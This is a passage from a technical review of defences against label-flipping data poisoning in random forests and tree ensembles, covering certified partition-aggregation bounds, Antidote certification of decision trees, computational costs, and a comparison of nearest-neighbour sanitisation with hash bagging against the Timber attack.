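| Single model, altered examples deleted | 0.841 | 0.874 |
| Ensemble, altered examples sent to one model | 0.722 | 0.845 |
| Ensemble, altered examples spread evenly | 0.722 | 0.816 |

On Musk2, both ensembles did worse than no defence, even though the defender knew every wrong label. Bena and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to the altered examples lying in only one or two of its three main clusters. Sending all the altered examples to one model can leave the other models with few examples from those clusters. Spreading the altered examples evenly avoids this but gave the same recall, so the small training sets are probably the larger problem.

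On Spambase, sending the altered examples to one model recovered about 36% of the lost recall, while deleting them recovered about 61% (both calculated from the undefended model's clean recall of 0.918). The argument for Sink is that real indicators make mistakes, and a correctly labelled example that they wrongly flag still helps to train one model instead of being deleted. The experiments don't test this, because they don't include a model trained after deleting the examples that the indicators flagged.

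Bena and colleagues left Musk2 out of the main comparison, so its results come from Spambase alone. They also redefined Δ as the difference between the defended and undefended models trained on the same data. This corrects the weakness of the earlier measure, which favoured ensembles that started from a lower clean accuracy. The table gives this gain in recall, averaged over both attacks and all rates and sizes.

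| Method | Gain in recall over the undefended model |
|---|---|
| Count with Sink | 0.020 |
| Hash | 0.014 |
| Count with Round-robin | 0.013 |
| Max with Round-robin | 0.011 |
| Max with Sink | −0.468 |

The best risk-based method beats the hash by 0.006, or about three of the roughly 450 spam messages in the test set. Max with Sink fails badly, probably because a single risky indicator sends an example to the first model, leaving too few examples for the others to learn from.

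The gain depends strongly on the poisoning rate, as it did for the partitioned forests. At rates up to 5%, the risk-based ensembles did slightly worse on average than the undefended model. At 6% and above, Count with Sink raised recall by 0.047. Its largest gains at these rates were 0.031 against the boundary attack, with nine models, and 0.055 against the other attack, with 15 models. Larger ensembles did no better, which Bena and colleagues attribute to the smaller training set each model receives.

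The comparison with the hash may also favour the new method. The two attacks choose labels by distance from a linear boundary and from cluster centres, and two of the three indicators measure almost the same distances, so an attacker who used another rule might avoid the indicators. The hash has no thresholds, whereas Bena and colleagues set different ones for each attack after studying the data. A real defender wouldn't know which attack to tune for.

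There is even less evidence for random forests. Bena and colleagues report no results for forests, and the only base model they name is a single decision tree, in the settings for their timing tests. The undefended model's clean accuracy on Spambase, 91.2%, also looks more like that of one tree than that of the earlier forest, which scored 94.9%. If the main experiments also used trees, some of the gain may come from replacing one tree with a vote among several, which a random forest already has. The method could use forests as base models, but the relevant comparison would be with an ordinary forest trained on the same poisoned data, and Bena and colleagues don't report one.

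## Proving how many altered examples a prediction survives

In a partitioned ensemble, a flipped label can affect only one forest, so the defender can calculate a certificate from the votes alone. A certificate is a proven number of training-set changes that cannot alter a prediction.

### From the lead in the vote to a certificate

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved this for any deterministic learning algorithm, although their own experiments use neural networks. Their method trains one model directly on each hash group, without dealing out the examples, and the class with the most votes wins. Suppose a models vote for the winner and b for the runner-up. An attacker who flips r labels reaches at most r models, and at worst all of them switch from the winner to the runner-up. The vote then stands at

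a − r against b + r

so each switch reduces the lead by two. The winner stays ahead while a − r is larger than b + r. If the two are equal, Levine and Feizi give the win to the class with the lower number (their classes carry numbers instead of names). Rounded down to a whole number, the certificate is therefore

r = ⌊(a − b) / 2⌋ if the winner has the lower number

r = ⌊(a − b − 1) / 2⌋ if the runner-up has the lower number

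With more than two classes, the defender repeats the calculation for each rival class and keeps the smallest result.

In an ensemble of 21 forests with two classes, a vote of 15 to 6 survives four flips, which at worst leave it at 11 to 10, but a fifth could reverse it. A unanimous vote survives ten flips, and a vote of 11 to 10 survives none. With two classes, ties are possible only when the number of forests is even, and they go to the class with the lower number. A vote of 7 to 3 among ten forests therefore survives two flips if the winning class has the lower number, and only one otherwise.

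The defender doesn't need the unaltered data. If a forest ensemble trained on suspect data votes 15 to 6, and the attacker flipped no more than four labels, then an ensemble trained on the original labels would have made the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, since the proof doesn't use the true class. Levine and Feizi therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that the ensemble classifies correctly and with a certificate of at least a given size.

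The proof also requires that a model stays exactly the same when its own data stays the same. Forests use random numbers to draw their samples and features, so each forest needs its own fixed random seed. If all 21 forests took their random numbers from one shared sequence, a flipped label in the first forest's data could change how many numbers that forest used, and so change all the forests trained after it.

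### How small these certificates are

Ten flips affect 0.6% of the 1,628 training examples in Musk2. A unanimous vote would need at least 327 voters to survive a 10% poisoning rate, or 163 flips, and each voter would train on about five examples.

At a fixed poisoning rate, a larger dataset doesn't give each voter more examples. If the rate is q, a dataset of n examples contains qn flips. Surviving them takes about 2qn voters, so each voter gets about 1/(2q) examples. That is five examples at a 10% rate, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. These are upper limits, because they assume that every voter agrees.

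Certificates are small partly because the proof treats a single flipped label as enough to reverse a forest's vote. Each forest has about 78 training examples, and reversing its vote would often take several flips. On Musk2, 21 forests lost less than one percentage point of accuracy when 20% of the labels were flipped at random, a rate more than 30 times higher than their best certificate covers. Part of that gap exists because random flips are not the most harmful ones.

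The next table gives Levine and Feizi's neural network results for increasing numbers of voters, under attacks that add or remove training images. The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the ensemble (%) | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
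| MNIST digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |

On MNIST, going from 1,200 models to 3,000 raises the median certificate but lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. On the other two datasets, adding models lowers both. More models raise the largest possible certificate, but models trained on too little data disagree more often, which narrows the winning class's lead in the vote.

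If the attacker can change only labels, the features are still trustworthy, and every model can learn from all of them. Levine and Feizi first train a network to describe the images without using any labels. Each model in the ensemble then uses that description and the labels from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the ensemble has an accuracy of 89.0% and a median certificate of 392 label flips.

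In the most extreme version of this idea, each voter receives only one label. It was tested on the MNIST digits 1 and 7 with 13,007 voters. A clustering algorithm first divides the images into two groups by appearance. Each voter then assumes that images in the same group as its labelled image share its label and that the others have the opposite label. The ensemble is 95.5% accurate, and every prediction survives 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. This works because the clusters almost match the classes, which a defender can't expect in most tabular datasets. An ordinary random forest can't learn from unlabelled examples, so the defender would have to add a separate method for that step.

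### Flipped labels, added examples and altered features

Anisetti and colleagues divide each hash group among the forests, so whether the certificate applies to their ensemble depends on what the attacker changes.

The guarantee holds for label flips because they leave every example with the same forest. If each forest has a fixed seed, a flip can change only one forest's vote, so a vote of 15 to 6 survives four flips. Levine and Feizi also sort examples by their features and then deal them out in equal shares when defending against label flips alone. On MNIST with 3,000 models, the equal shares raised the median certificate from 606 flips to 645.

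The proof does not hold when an attacker can add examples. Suppose a group of six examples goes to three forests in the order A, B, C, A, B, C, and an attacker adds one example at the front of the group. The new example goes to forest A, the old first example moves from A to B, the second moves from B to C, and so on. All six original examples change forests, which alters all three training sets. A unanimous vote could then change, so the general certificate is zero. An altered feature usually moves an example from one group to another, which can cause the same shift in both groups.

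A defender can cover these attacks by skipping the dealing and training one forest on each group, though this leaves the groups slightly unequal in size. The assignment then depends only on the example itself, as Levine and Feizi's general proof requires. Adding or removing an example affects one forest, but altering a feature can affect two, the one the example leaves and the one it joins. A vote of 15 to 6 therefore survives four additions but only two alterations.

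*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such certificates also cover backdoors, provided the trigger pattern doesn't fool a model trained on clean data. This again requires a very large number of voters. The backdoor that succeeded against the MNIST forest at a 5% rate altered 400 of 8,000 training images. If each altered image can affect two voters, a unanimous vote needs 1,601 voters to withstand the attack, which leaves about five training images per voter.

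### Voters that share training examples

A random forest already contains many voters with different training samples, so it might seem to have a certificate of its own. It has none. Bagging, the general name for voting among models trained on random samples, lets one example reach many voters. If each voter draws s examples with replacement from n, the chance that its sample includes at least one of r flipped labels is

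p = 1 − (1 − r/n)ˢ

At worst, every voter reached by an altered example switches from the winner to the runner-up. If these voters are a share p of the total, the prediction is guaranteed only when the winner's lead is larger than 2p of all votes. In an ordinary forest, each tree's sample is as large as the training set (s = n), and a single flipped label reaches about 63% of the trees, so the lead would have to exceed 126% of the votes, which is impossible. Levine and Feizi make the same point about samples of half the data, where one altered example reaches half the voters.

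Much smaller samples do allow certificates. With 78 draws per voter on Musk2, a unanimous vote would survive 14 flips if the defender could train unlimited voters. A defender with a limited number has to estimate the winner's share of that unlimited vote. If 100 voters all agree, the share is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the certificate drops to 11 flips (all calculated from the formula above). That is one more flip than 21 partitioned forests can guarantee, but it requires almost five times as many voters and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

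Jia, Cao and Gong developed certificates for bagging at about the same time as Levine and Feizi developed theirs. Levine and Feizi report that the bagging certificates have a smaller median than their own on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Hash bagging, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the random draws with hash functions. One hash function divides the data into disjoint parts, and another can divide the same data differently to add voters. The defender then knows exactly how many voters each example reaches. Dividing Musk2 three times, into 21 parts each time, would give 63 forests, and each label would reach three of them. If the 63 forests drew their samples at random, a label would also reach three on average, but the most widely shared label would probably reach about ten, and an attacker could target that one.

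When the vote is unanimous, the certificate for these 63 forests is no larger than for the original 21. Ten flips can affect at most 30 forests, so the vote is still at least 33 to 30, but an eleventh flip could reverse it. The extra forests may still make the vote steadier.

According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, hash bagging is meant to improve collective robustness, which concerns how many predictions a single attack can change together. An ordinary certificate treats each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of flips for every test example. Suppose 21 partitioned forests make 100 predictions, all by 11 votes to 10, so that each prediction has a certificate of zero. One flip reaches only one forest, so it can reverse only the predictions in which that forest voted with the majority. If the forests share the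 majorities evenly, one flip can reverse at most about 52 of the 100 predictions. Calzavara and colleagues later used hash bagging as a defence against Timber.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) also trains several voters on each example, in a fixed pattern that lets the defender work out which voters an altered example reaches. Some of those voters may already have picked a losing class, so changing them does less harm than the simple calculation allows for, and the certificate can be larger.

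In general, further improvement may be limited to a constant factor. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, voting among models trained on disjoint parts of the data comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection. This holds only if each model is trained with the learning algorithm that needs the fewest examples.

### Counting the flips that each voter can withstand

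A certificate based only on votes assumes that one flipped label is enough to change any model's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates, for each model, the smallest number of flips in its own part of the data that would change its vote. It then uses these numbers to find the fewest flips in total that would change the ensemble's prediction.

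With two classes, the second step is simple. To reverse a vote of 15 to 6, an attacker has to change the votes of five of the 15 forests. Suppose the five easiest to change need 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 flips. The attacker needs 12 flips, so the prediction survives 11 instead of four. With more classes, each forest can change its vote in several ways, and the problem becomes a form of the knapsack problem, in which the aim is to choose the best selection of items within a limit. For each class, the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of forests.

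On CIFAR-10, ten partitions certified this way withstood up to 26.5% more label flips in the median than 1,000 partitions with the older certificate. An ensemble might therefore not need hundreds of voters to have a useful certificate.

For forests, this could make a large difference. With 21 forests on Musk2, an attacker has to change the votes of 11 to reverse a unanimous prediction. If changing each vote took at least 15 flips, the prediction would survive 164 flips, enough for a 10% poisoning rate without cutting the data into parts of five examples. But 15 flips are 19% of a forest's 78 examples, and the defender would have to prove that no set of 14 flips could change the forest's vote.

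Mohgaonkar and colleagues can't prove how many altered examples a random forest's prediction survives, because their base models are neural networks and, in one experiment, a linear classifier. Their main method treats a network as infinitely wide, which makes it equivalent to a simpler kind of model that they can analyse exactly. Nothing similar applies to a forest, so a certificate for one would have to come from analysing how its trees grow.

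### Following every tree that could result

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) presents Antidote, a tool that certifies predictions of an ordinary decision tree without changing how the tree learns. Antidote assumes that an attacker may have added up to n examples to the training set, and tries to prove that removing any n or fewer examples would leave a given prediction the same.

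Growing a new tree for each possibility would take far too long. For 1,000 training examples and up to ten additions, there are about 10²³ possible original datasets. Antidote instead works with ranges:

1. For each candidate split, it calculates the lowest and highest impurity that the two children could have after any permitted removal.
2. It discards a split only if another split is better in every case.
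3. It follows the test example through each remaining split, keeping only the training examples that go the same way.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches the maximum depth.
5. In the last node, it calculates the range of possible shares for each class. If the lowest share of one class is above the highest share of every other, the prediction has a certificate.

In an example from the paper, 13 training examples have one numerical feature and are either white or black. The best split is at 10, and it stays the best whichever two examples the attacker may have added. A test example with the value 5 goes left, where there are seven white examples and two black ones. Removing two white examples lowers the white share to 5/7, and removing both black ones raises it to 1. White remains the majority throughout, so the prediction survives two additions. Checking this directly would require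 training 92 trees.

The method certifies only predictions that cannot change, but it may miss some of them. Much of this imprecision arises when several splits remain possible. Antidote can save time by combining the resulting datasets into one description, but that description also covers datasets that could never occur. In one of the paper's examples, combining two sets that each allow one removal produces a set that allows five. Tracking the datasets separately is more precise but slower.

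Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth 1 to 4 on iris flowers (120 training examples), mammograms (664), breast cancer (456) and the MNIST digits 1 and 7 (13,007). They used greyscale and black-and-white versions of the digits and tried to certify 100 test images in each. The table shows results on the black-and-white version with up to 64 added images, about 0.5% of the training set, when Antidote tracked datasets separately.

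| Tree depth | Accuracy of the tree (%) | Average time per test image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.7 | 0.3 s |
| 2 | 97.4 | 0.5 s |
| 3 | 97.8 | 32 s |
| 4 | 98.3 | 933 s |

At depth 3, Antidote certified 52 of the 100 images, using an average of 1,650 MB of memory. When it combined the datasets, it took 0.7 seconds and used 150 MB but certified only 15 images.

Greyscale images are harder because each pixel offers many possible thresholds. At depth 2, Antidote certified 38 of 100 images against 64 additions, taking about 800 seconds for each. At depth 3, every attempt with separate tracking exceeded the one-hour limit, even for additions of 0.05%. The largest certificate highlighted in the paper covers 192 additions, or 1.5% of the training set, for one image of a seven, and took 90 seconds to find.

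These certificates don't cover label flips. Removing a flipped example doesn't restore the correctly labelled one, so the original dataset isn't among those that Antidote analyses.

### Certificates for label flips in a single tree

Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, extended the tool to label flips and missing examples, and to combinations of these changes with added ones. For up to l flips in a node of n examples, c of which belong to a given class, the share of that class lies between

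(c − min(l, c)) / n and (c + min(l, n − c)) / n

The eleven-example node described earlier shows how this works and why it sometimes fails. Its best split sends four positives and one negative to the left, while the rival split sends four positives and two negatives there. Suppose a new example would go left under both splits, and the attacker can flip one label. That flip can make the rival the better split, so the analysis must consider both. Under the original split, between 60% and 100% of the examples on the left are positive, so the prediction stays positive. Under the rival split, the range is 50% to 83%, and because 50% is a tie, the analysis gives no certificate.

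The prediction can't change. To produce the tie, the attacker has to flip a positive on the left of the rival split, but that flip makes the rival worse than the original, so the tree wouldn't use it. In every other case, positives are still the majority on the left. The analysis misses this because it calculates the ranges for the split and the leaf separately, as if different flips could produce each.

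Meyer and colleagues increased the depth for each dataset until another level raised accuracy by no more than one point. They used depth 1 for Drug Consumption (1,262 training examples) and COMPAS, which contains criminal records (4,629), and depth 2 for Adult Income (32,561) and black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7. The table gives the percentage of test examples with a certificate.

| Dataset | Accuracy of the tree (%) | 0.05% flipped | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
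|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 76 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 64 | 81.9 | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income | 83 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 97 | 100 | 95 | 88 | 70 | 63 | 38 |

The highest rate in the table is only a tenth of the maximum that Calzavara and colleagues consider realistic for an attack. The datasets differ mainly because the first split separates the classes better in some than in others. COMPAS has the weakest first split, so a few flips can make another split look better.

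Assuming a more limited attacker allows more predictions to be certified. If only positive labels of Black people in COMPAS can be wrong, the share of predictions certified at 0.4% rises from 20.6% to 50.5%. A spam filter's owner could model a rogue mailbox the same way, if the features identify the mailbox and the owner knows which one to suspect. Protection can also differ between groups. With no restriction on whose labels may be wrong, 50.4% of predictions for White women in COMPAS were certified at 0.4%, but none for Black people were.

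Fewer predictions are certified as trees get deeper. On Drug Consumption with 0.1% of labels flipped, 94.5% of test examples had certificates at depth 1, 83.8% at depth 2 and 8.5% at depth 3. This happens because all the flips could fall in the branch the test example enters. If a split divides the data in half, a limit of 0.1% for the whole dataset becomes 0.2% in each branch, and it grows again at the next level.

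The time also rises steeply with the number of flips. For one Adult Income prediction, the tool took 0.6 seconds at a flip rate of 0.1%, 810 seconds at 0.4% and 5,200 seconds at 0.6%. The run at 0.6% also needed 60 GB of memory. Predictions on the other datasets, which have far fewer distinct feature values, typically took less than a tenth of a second.

A prediction without a certificate may still be safe. Meyer and colleagues trained trees on randomly altered versions of COMPAS and, with 1% of the labels flipped, found changed predictions for 15 of 100 test examples. The tool certifies only 3% of predictions at that rate, so for more than 80% nobody knows whether a harmful set of flips exists. An attack that searches for harmful flips, such as a version of Timber aimed at one prediction, would probably find them in more of these cases than random trials.

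### What a whole forest would need

In 2021, Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that their method was limited to decision trees. Applying it to a random forest raises several problems.

The forest's random choices are the easiest to deal with. A fixed seed can determine each tree's bootstrap sample in advance, although flipping an example that appears three times in a sample counts as three flips for that tree. The random choice of features is harder to fix, because a flip that changes one node can also change which random numbers later nodes receive. Assigning a separate seed to each position in the tree would prevent this.

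Tree depth is a more serious obstacle. The published certificates cover trees of at most four levels, whereas forests usually grow their trees until a leaf can hold a single training example. If the test example ends up in such a leaf, flipping the label of that one training example changes the leaf's prediction, so the analysis can't certify even one flip. The forest's vote might survive the flip because other trees rely on different examples, but analysing each tree separately can't prove it.

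If more than half of the trees vote for the same class, and each of those trees has a certificate for r label flips, the forest's majority vote also survives r flips. This holds even though one flipped label can affect most of the trees, because each tree's certificate already allows for all r flips. Larger leaves would make trees easier to certify, since a leaf with 51 examples of one class keeps its majority after any 25 flips, as long as the splits above it stay the same. A certificate would still require proof that those splits stay the same, or that every alternative path leads to the same class.

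A partitioned ensemble of shallow trees would be easier to certify than one of full forests. The analysis by Meyer and colleagues could give a minimum number of flips for each tree, and the method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues could add up these minimums across the ensemble. Neither paper tests this combination. The combination would also give up much of what makes a random forest accurate, since each voter would be a single small tree trained on a fraction of the data.

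## Time and memory that each defence needs

Certifying one prediction of a single tree can take more than an hour. The other defences require most of their extra computation only once, before the first prediction, although voting among several forests also adds computation to every later prediction.

The table gives formulas for the main time and memory requirements, where n is the number of training examples, T the number of trees in a forest and N the number of forests in an ensemble. It also gives the resulting figures for the Android malware data, which has 11,607 training examples and 1,000 features. These figures are calculated, not measured, and assume 100 trees per forest, the default in Weka's *Class RandomForest*.

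| Defence | Work during training | Android malware data | Trees per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (single forest) | T trees on n examples | 100 trees on 11,607 examples | 100 |
| Larger leaves | the same, but growth stops earlier | about 17% less sorting with 50 examples per leaf | 100 |
| Relabelling by nearest neighbours | n(n − 1) distances, then one forest | 135 million distances | 100 |
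| Relabelling from t trusted examples | t(n − t) distances, then one forest | 6 million distances if 5% are trusted, 25 million if 25% are | 100 |
| Partitioned ensemble | NT trees on n/N examples each | 2,100 trees on about 553 examples each (N = 21) | 2,100 |
| Hash bagging, data divided r times | rNT trees on n/N examples each | 6,300 trees on about 553 examples each (N = 21, r = 3) | 6,300 |

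### Growing the trees

Most of the work in growing a tree goes into sorting the examples at each node by the features under consideration. Sorting s examples takes about s log₂ s comparisons. If the tree is balanced and considers m features at each node, adding up the levels gives

comparisons per tree ≈ ½ · m · n · (log₂ n)²

With 1,000 features, Weka considers ten at each node by default. This takes about 10.6 million comparisons per tree and 1.1 billion for the forest. Real trees are less balanced, so they need more comparisons.

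Larger leaves reduce the computation needed for training and prediction. With at least 50 examples in each leaf, a tree has at most 232 leaves, while a fully grown tree could have more than 7,000. The forest therefore uses less memory, and each prediction takes about eight tests per tree instead of 13 or 14.

The noise-tolerant split criteria change only the formula that scores each candidate split, so they should add little to the computation needed to train one forest. Choosing their settings adds more. Wilton and Ye tried five values of λ, each on 80% of the data, and then trained the final forest, which comes to about five times the work of training once.

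### Searching for neighbours

Relabelling by nearest neighbours adds no work at prediction time, but the search can take more work than growing the forest. Computing the 135 million distances over 1,000 features each takes 135 billion comparisons, over 100 times as many as the forest needs. This ratio is only a rough guide to time, because a step in a distance calculation is usually faster than a step in a sort.

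A program can avoid much of this work. The distance between two apps is the same in both directions, so half of the calculations are unnecessary. About 92% of the values in this dataset are zero, so the average app has only 76 nonzero features, and a distance calculation can skip every feature that is zero in both apps. Later passes need no new distances because relabelling doesn't change the features. The program can store each app's ten nearest neighbours, which takes less than half a megabyte, and repeat only the vote.

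As the dataset grows, the work of the search increases faster than the work of growing a forest. Ten times as many examples require 100 times as many distance calculations, but only about 16 times as much sorting to grow the forest. Search indexes can help, but less so when the data has many features.

Some sanitisation methods also need a lot of memory. One example is the LSD defence of Taheri and colleagues, which uses a network of similar apps. If the trusted set were a third the size of the Android training set, a complete network would hold about 240 million similarity values and take up 1.9 GB. Linking each app only to its nearest neighbours would take far less memory.

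Sanitisation can also use forests instead of distances. *Cross-validation for detecting label poisoning attacks*, by Yasarathna, Munasinghe and colleagues, studies this approach for random forests. Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation trains ten forests, each on nine tenths of the data, so with the final forest included, it takes about ten times as much computation as training once. A defender could get similar evidence with less computation from one forest, by comparing each label with the votes of the trees whose bootstrap samples missed that example. Weka can store those votes during training.

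### Why the ensemble can finish sooner and still do more work

Elapsed time is how long the user waits. CPU time is the total time that all the processor cores spend working. If one core trains a model in three seconds, both figures are three seconds. If three cores each train a smaller model in two seconds, working at the same time, the elapsed time falls to two seconds but the CPU time rises to six.

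Anisetti and colleagues measured the partitioned ensemble's time and memory use on the Android malware data, averaging five runs on a virtual machine with 16 cores and 48 GB of memory.

| Measurement | Single forest | Three forests |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, training only | 3.18 s | 2.29 s |
| CPU time, creating the training sets and training | about 25 s | about 45 s |
| Peak memory, creating the training sets and training | about 1 GB | about 3.75 GB |

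Training time fell by 28%, while CPU time rose by 80% and peak memory almost quadrupled. Adding more forests had little effect on CPU time or memory. Elapsed time fell until there were about nine forests, then levelled off and rose slightly from 17 onwards.

The elapsed times exclude hashing the examples and dealing them out to the forests, which took up to 2.46 seconds on this dataset regardless of the number of forests. A single forest doesn't need this step. With it included, three forests take about 4.75 seconds, compared with 3.18 for a single forest, so the defence takes longer even on 16 cores.

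The comparison also depends on whether the single forest could use all 16 cores. Anisetti and colleagues trained the forests of an ensemble in parallel but don't say whether they did the same with the trees of the single forest. The single forest probably used one core, because Weka uses one core per forest unless the user changes a setting. OpenML (2017), an online record of machine learning experiments, lists the same default for version 3.8.1. The slight rise in time from 17 forests onwards also suggests this, since single-core forests would then outnumber the cores. The single forest's 100 trees can also be trained in parallel, and spreading them perfectly over 16 cores would cut its time from 3.18 seconds to about 0.2.

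Growing the trees can't account for most of the extra CPU time. Splitting the data actually reduces the sorting, because the formula for the whole ensemble becomes

comparisons ≈ ½ · T · m · n · (log₂(n/N))²

which is 22% lower for three forests than for one and 54% lower for 21. If each of the three forests used one core for 2.29 seconds, they would account for at most 6.9 of the 45 seconds.

Creating the training sets is a more likely source of the overhead. This step turns 11.6 million feature values into text before hashing them, and the work doesn't depend on the number of forests, which would explain why CPU time and memory rise once and then level off. The Java system that runs Weka also clears unused data from memory, and it can use other cores to do so. Peak memory can include unused data that Java hasn't yet cleared, so the method may need much less than 3.75 GB. Hashing the feature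 values without first converting them to text might avoid much of this overhead.

A defender with a 16-core machine may care only about elapsed time. The rise in CPU time from 25 to 45 seconds matters more on a single core, or with a cloud provider that charges for processor time. In the most demanding of the tests, CPU time rose further, to about 71 seconds, and peak memory reached about 4.2 GB.

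The ensemble has no speed advantage on small datasets. On Musk2, Spambase and the retinopathy data, training took less than 0.2 seconds and slowed as the number of forests grew. Even on the Android data, elapsed time barely changed with ensemble size when Anisetti and colleagues used only a quarter of the examples.

### Estimating risk before dividing the data

Bena and colleagues' risk-based ensemble takes much longer to prepare because it examines every example before assigning it to a model. They timed it on a ten-core laptop, using enlarged versions of Spambase with 2,500 to 20,000 examples. The full procedure took an average of 6.1 to 6.2 seconds, about 70 times as long as the undefended model's 0.087 seconds.

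Nearly all of that time went into the neighbourhood indicator, which took 6.06 seconds because of its clustering and neighbour search. The other indicators took about 0.2 seconds. The number of models hardly affected the time, which averaged 6.11 seconds for three models and 6.21 for 33.

The undefended model was a single decision tree, so the ratio of 70 doesn't apply to forests. The indicators don't depend on the type of model, so they would add the same six seconds to a forest's training time, but this would be a smaller proportional increase. The enlarged datasets kept Spambase's 57 features, and the search would probably take longer on the Android data, which has 1,000.

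### The cost of each prediction

An ensemble of 21 forests runs 2,100 trees for each prediction, compared with 100 in a single forest. The work grows less than 21-fold because trees trained on 553 examples are shallower than trees trained on 11,607. If the trees are balanced, a prediction takes about 19,000 tests in the ensemble and 1,350 in the single forest, or about 14 times as many. Running the forests on separate cores shortens the wait but doesn't change the total work.

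Anisetti and colleagues call the resources used for prediction negligible but give no figure. That is plausible for a few thousand test apps, but a mail provider that classifies millions of messages an hour would notice a 14-fold increase. It could give each of the 21 forests five trees, or 105 in total. Smaller forests might vote less reliably, and Anisetti and colleagues don't test them, leaving the tuning of forest settings to future work.

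The stored ensemble need not be much larger than a single forest. Each forest in the ensemble has as many trees as the single forest, but each tree learns from only 1/N of the data, so the maximum total number of leaves is about the same. The certificate also adds little computation, because it needs only the vote counts the ensemble has already produced.

Certified ensembles with more than 1,000 models increase the computation needed for prediction much further. Anisetti and colleagues point out that studies of ensembles this large often include no performance analysis.

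### Tuning, trusted data and human labour

Most of these defences have a setting that the defender must choose, such as the number of neighbours, the minimum leaf size or the number of forests. Suppose the defender uses five-fold cross-validation to compare a single forest with ensembles of ten different sizes, from three to 21 forests. This requires 55 training runs. If each run takes 25 seconds of CPU time for the single forest and 45 seconds for an ensemble, the comparison takes about 40 minutes.

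Better tuning may also require information that the defender lacks. Bena and colleagues' thresholds differ between attacks, so a defender would have to simulate the likely attacks first. If the labels used to compare settings are also poisoned, the defender may choose the wrong setting.

Obtaining trusted labels probably takes more time than anything else these defences require. Shahid and colleagues used trusted shares of 5% to 25%, which for the Android data would mean checking 580 to 2,902 apps. At five minutes per app (an assumption, since the time depends on the app and the tools), this would take an analyst 48 to 242 hours. A trusted set a third the size of the training set, as in the experiments of Taheri and colleagues, would take about 322 hours.

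Defences without trusted data can also require manual work if the defender wants a person to confirm each correction. A sanitiser that flagged 10% of the Android training set would leave 1,161 apps to review, which would take about 97 hours at five minutes per app. Larger leaves and partitioned ensembles avoid this work because they don't flag individual labels. In malware detection, a trusted set also needs repeated labelling, because it has to include new kinds of malware as they appear.

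## Two defences tested against the same attack

Most of the studies described so far test their own defence against their own attack, so their results don't show which defence protects a forest best. In a paper on Timber for a 2025 conference on secure machine learning, Calzavara and colleagues tested two defences on the same poisoned training sets. They used nearest-neighbour sanitisation, which changes labels that disagree with those of similar examples, and hash bagging, which trains several forests on small subsets of the data and takes a majority vote.

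### How the test worked

On each of four datasets, the experimenters set aside 20% of the examples for testing and tuned a forest on unaltered data. Timber and its early-stopping variant then each flipped 10% of the training labels, all in the positive class, choosing flips that damaged this forest. The experimenters retrained the forest on the poisoned labels with the same settings, first without a defence and then with each of the two defences.

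They chose each defence's settings by grid search, which tries every combination from a fixed list. For sanitisation, the list contained 4, 8 and 12 neighbours, thresholds of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, and one, three and five passes, which makes 27 combinations. The list omitted the threshold of 0.5 that Paudice and colleagues used in their main experiments, but this makes little difference, because with 4 or 8 neighbours any majority is above 0.6.

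The hash bagging settings ranged from 5 to 40 forests in steps of five, with each forest trained on 20%, 10%, 5% or 2.5% of the data, which makes 32 combinations. The subsets range from about 1,056 examples down to 132 on Musk2, and the smallest on Breast-Cancer has 11. Subsets can overlap, and some examples may not be in any of them. With 40 forests and 20% subsets, each example is used eight times on average. Five forests with 2.5% subsets use only an eighth of the training set in total.

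### What each defence recovered

The table gives F1 scores on the test set.

| Dataset | Attack | Clean | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, sanitisation | Poisoned, hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Timber | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| | Early stopping | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Wine | Timber | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| | Early stopping | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Spambase | Timber | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
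| | Early stopping | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Breast-Cancer | Timber | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| | Early stopping | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The benefit of a defence is the defended forest's F1 score minus that of the undefended poisoned forest. The remaining damage is the clean forest's F1 score minus the defended forest's. The table gives all three scores.

| Dataset | Attack | Benefit, sanitisation | Benefit, bagging | Remaining damage, sanitisation | Remaining damage, bagging |
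|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | Timber | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| | Early stopping | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Wine | Timber | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
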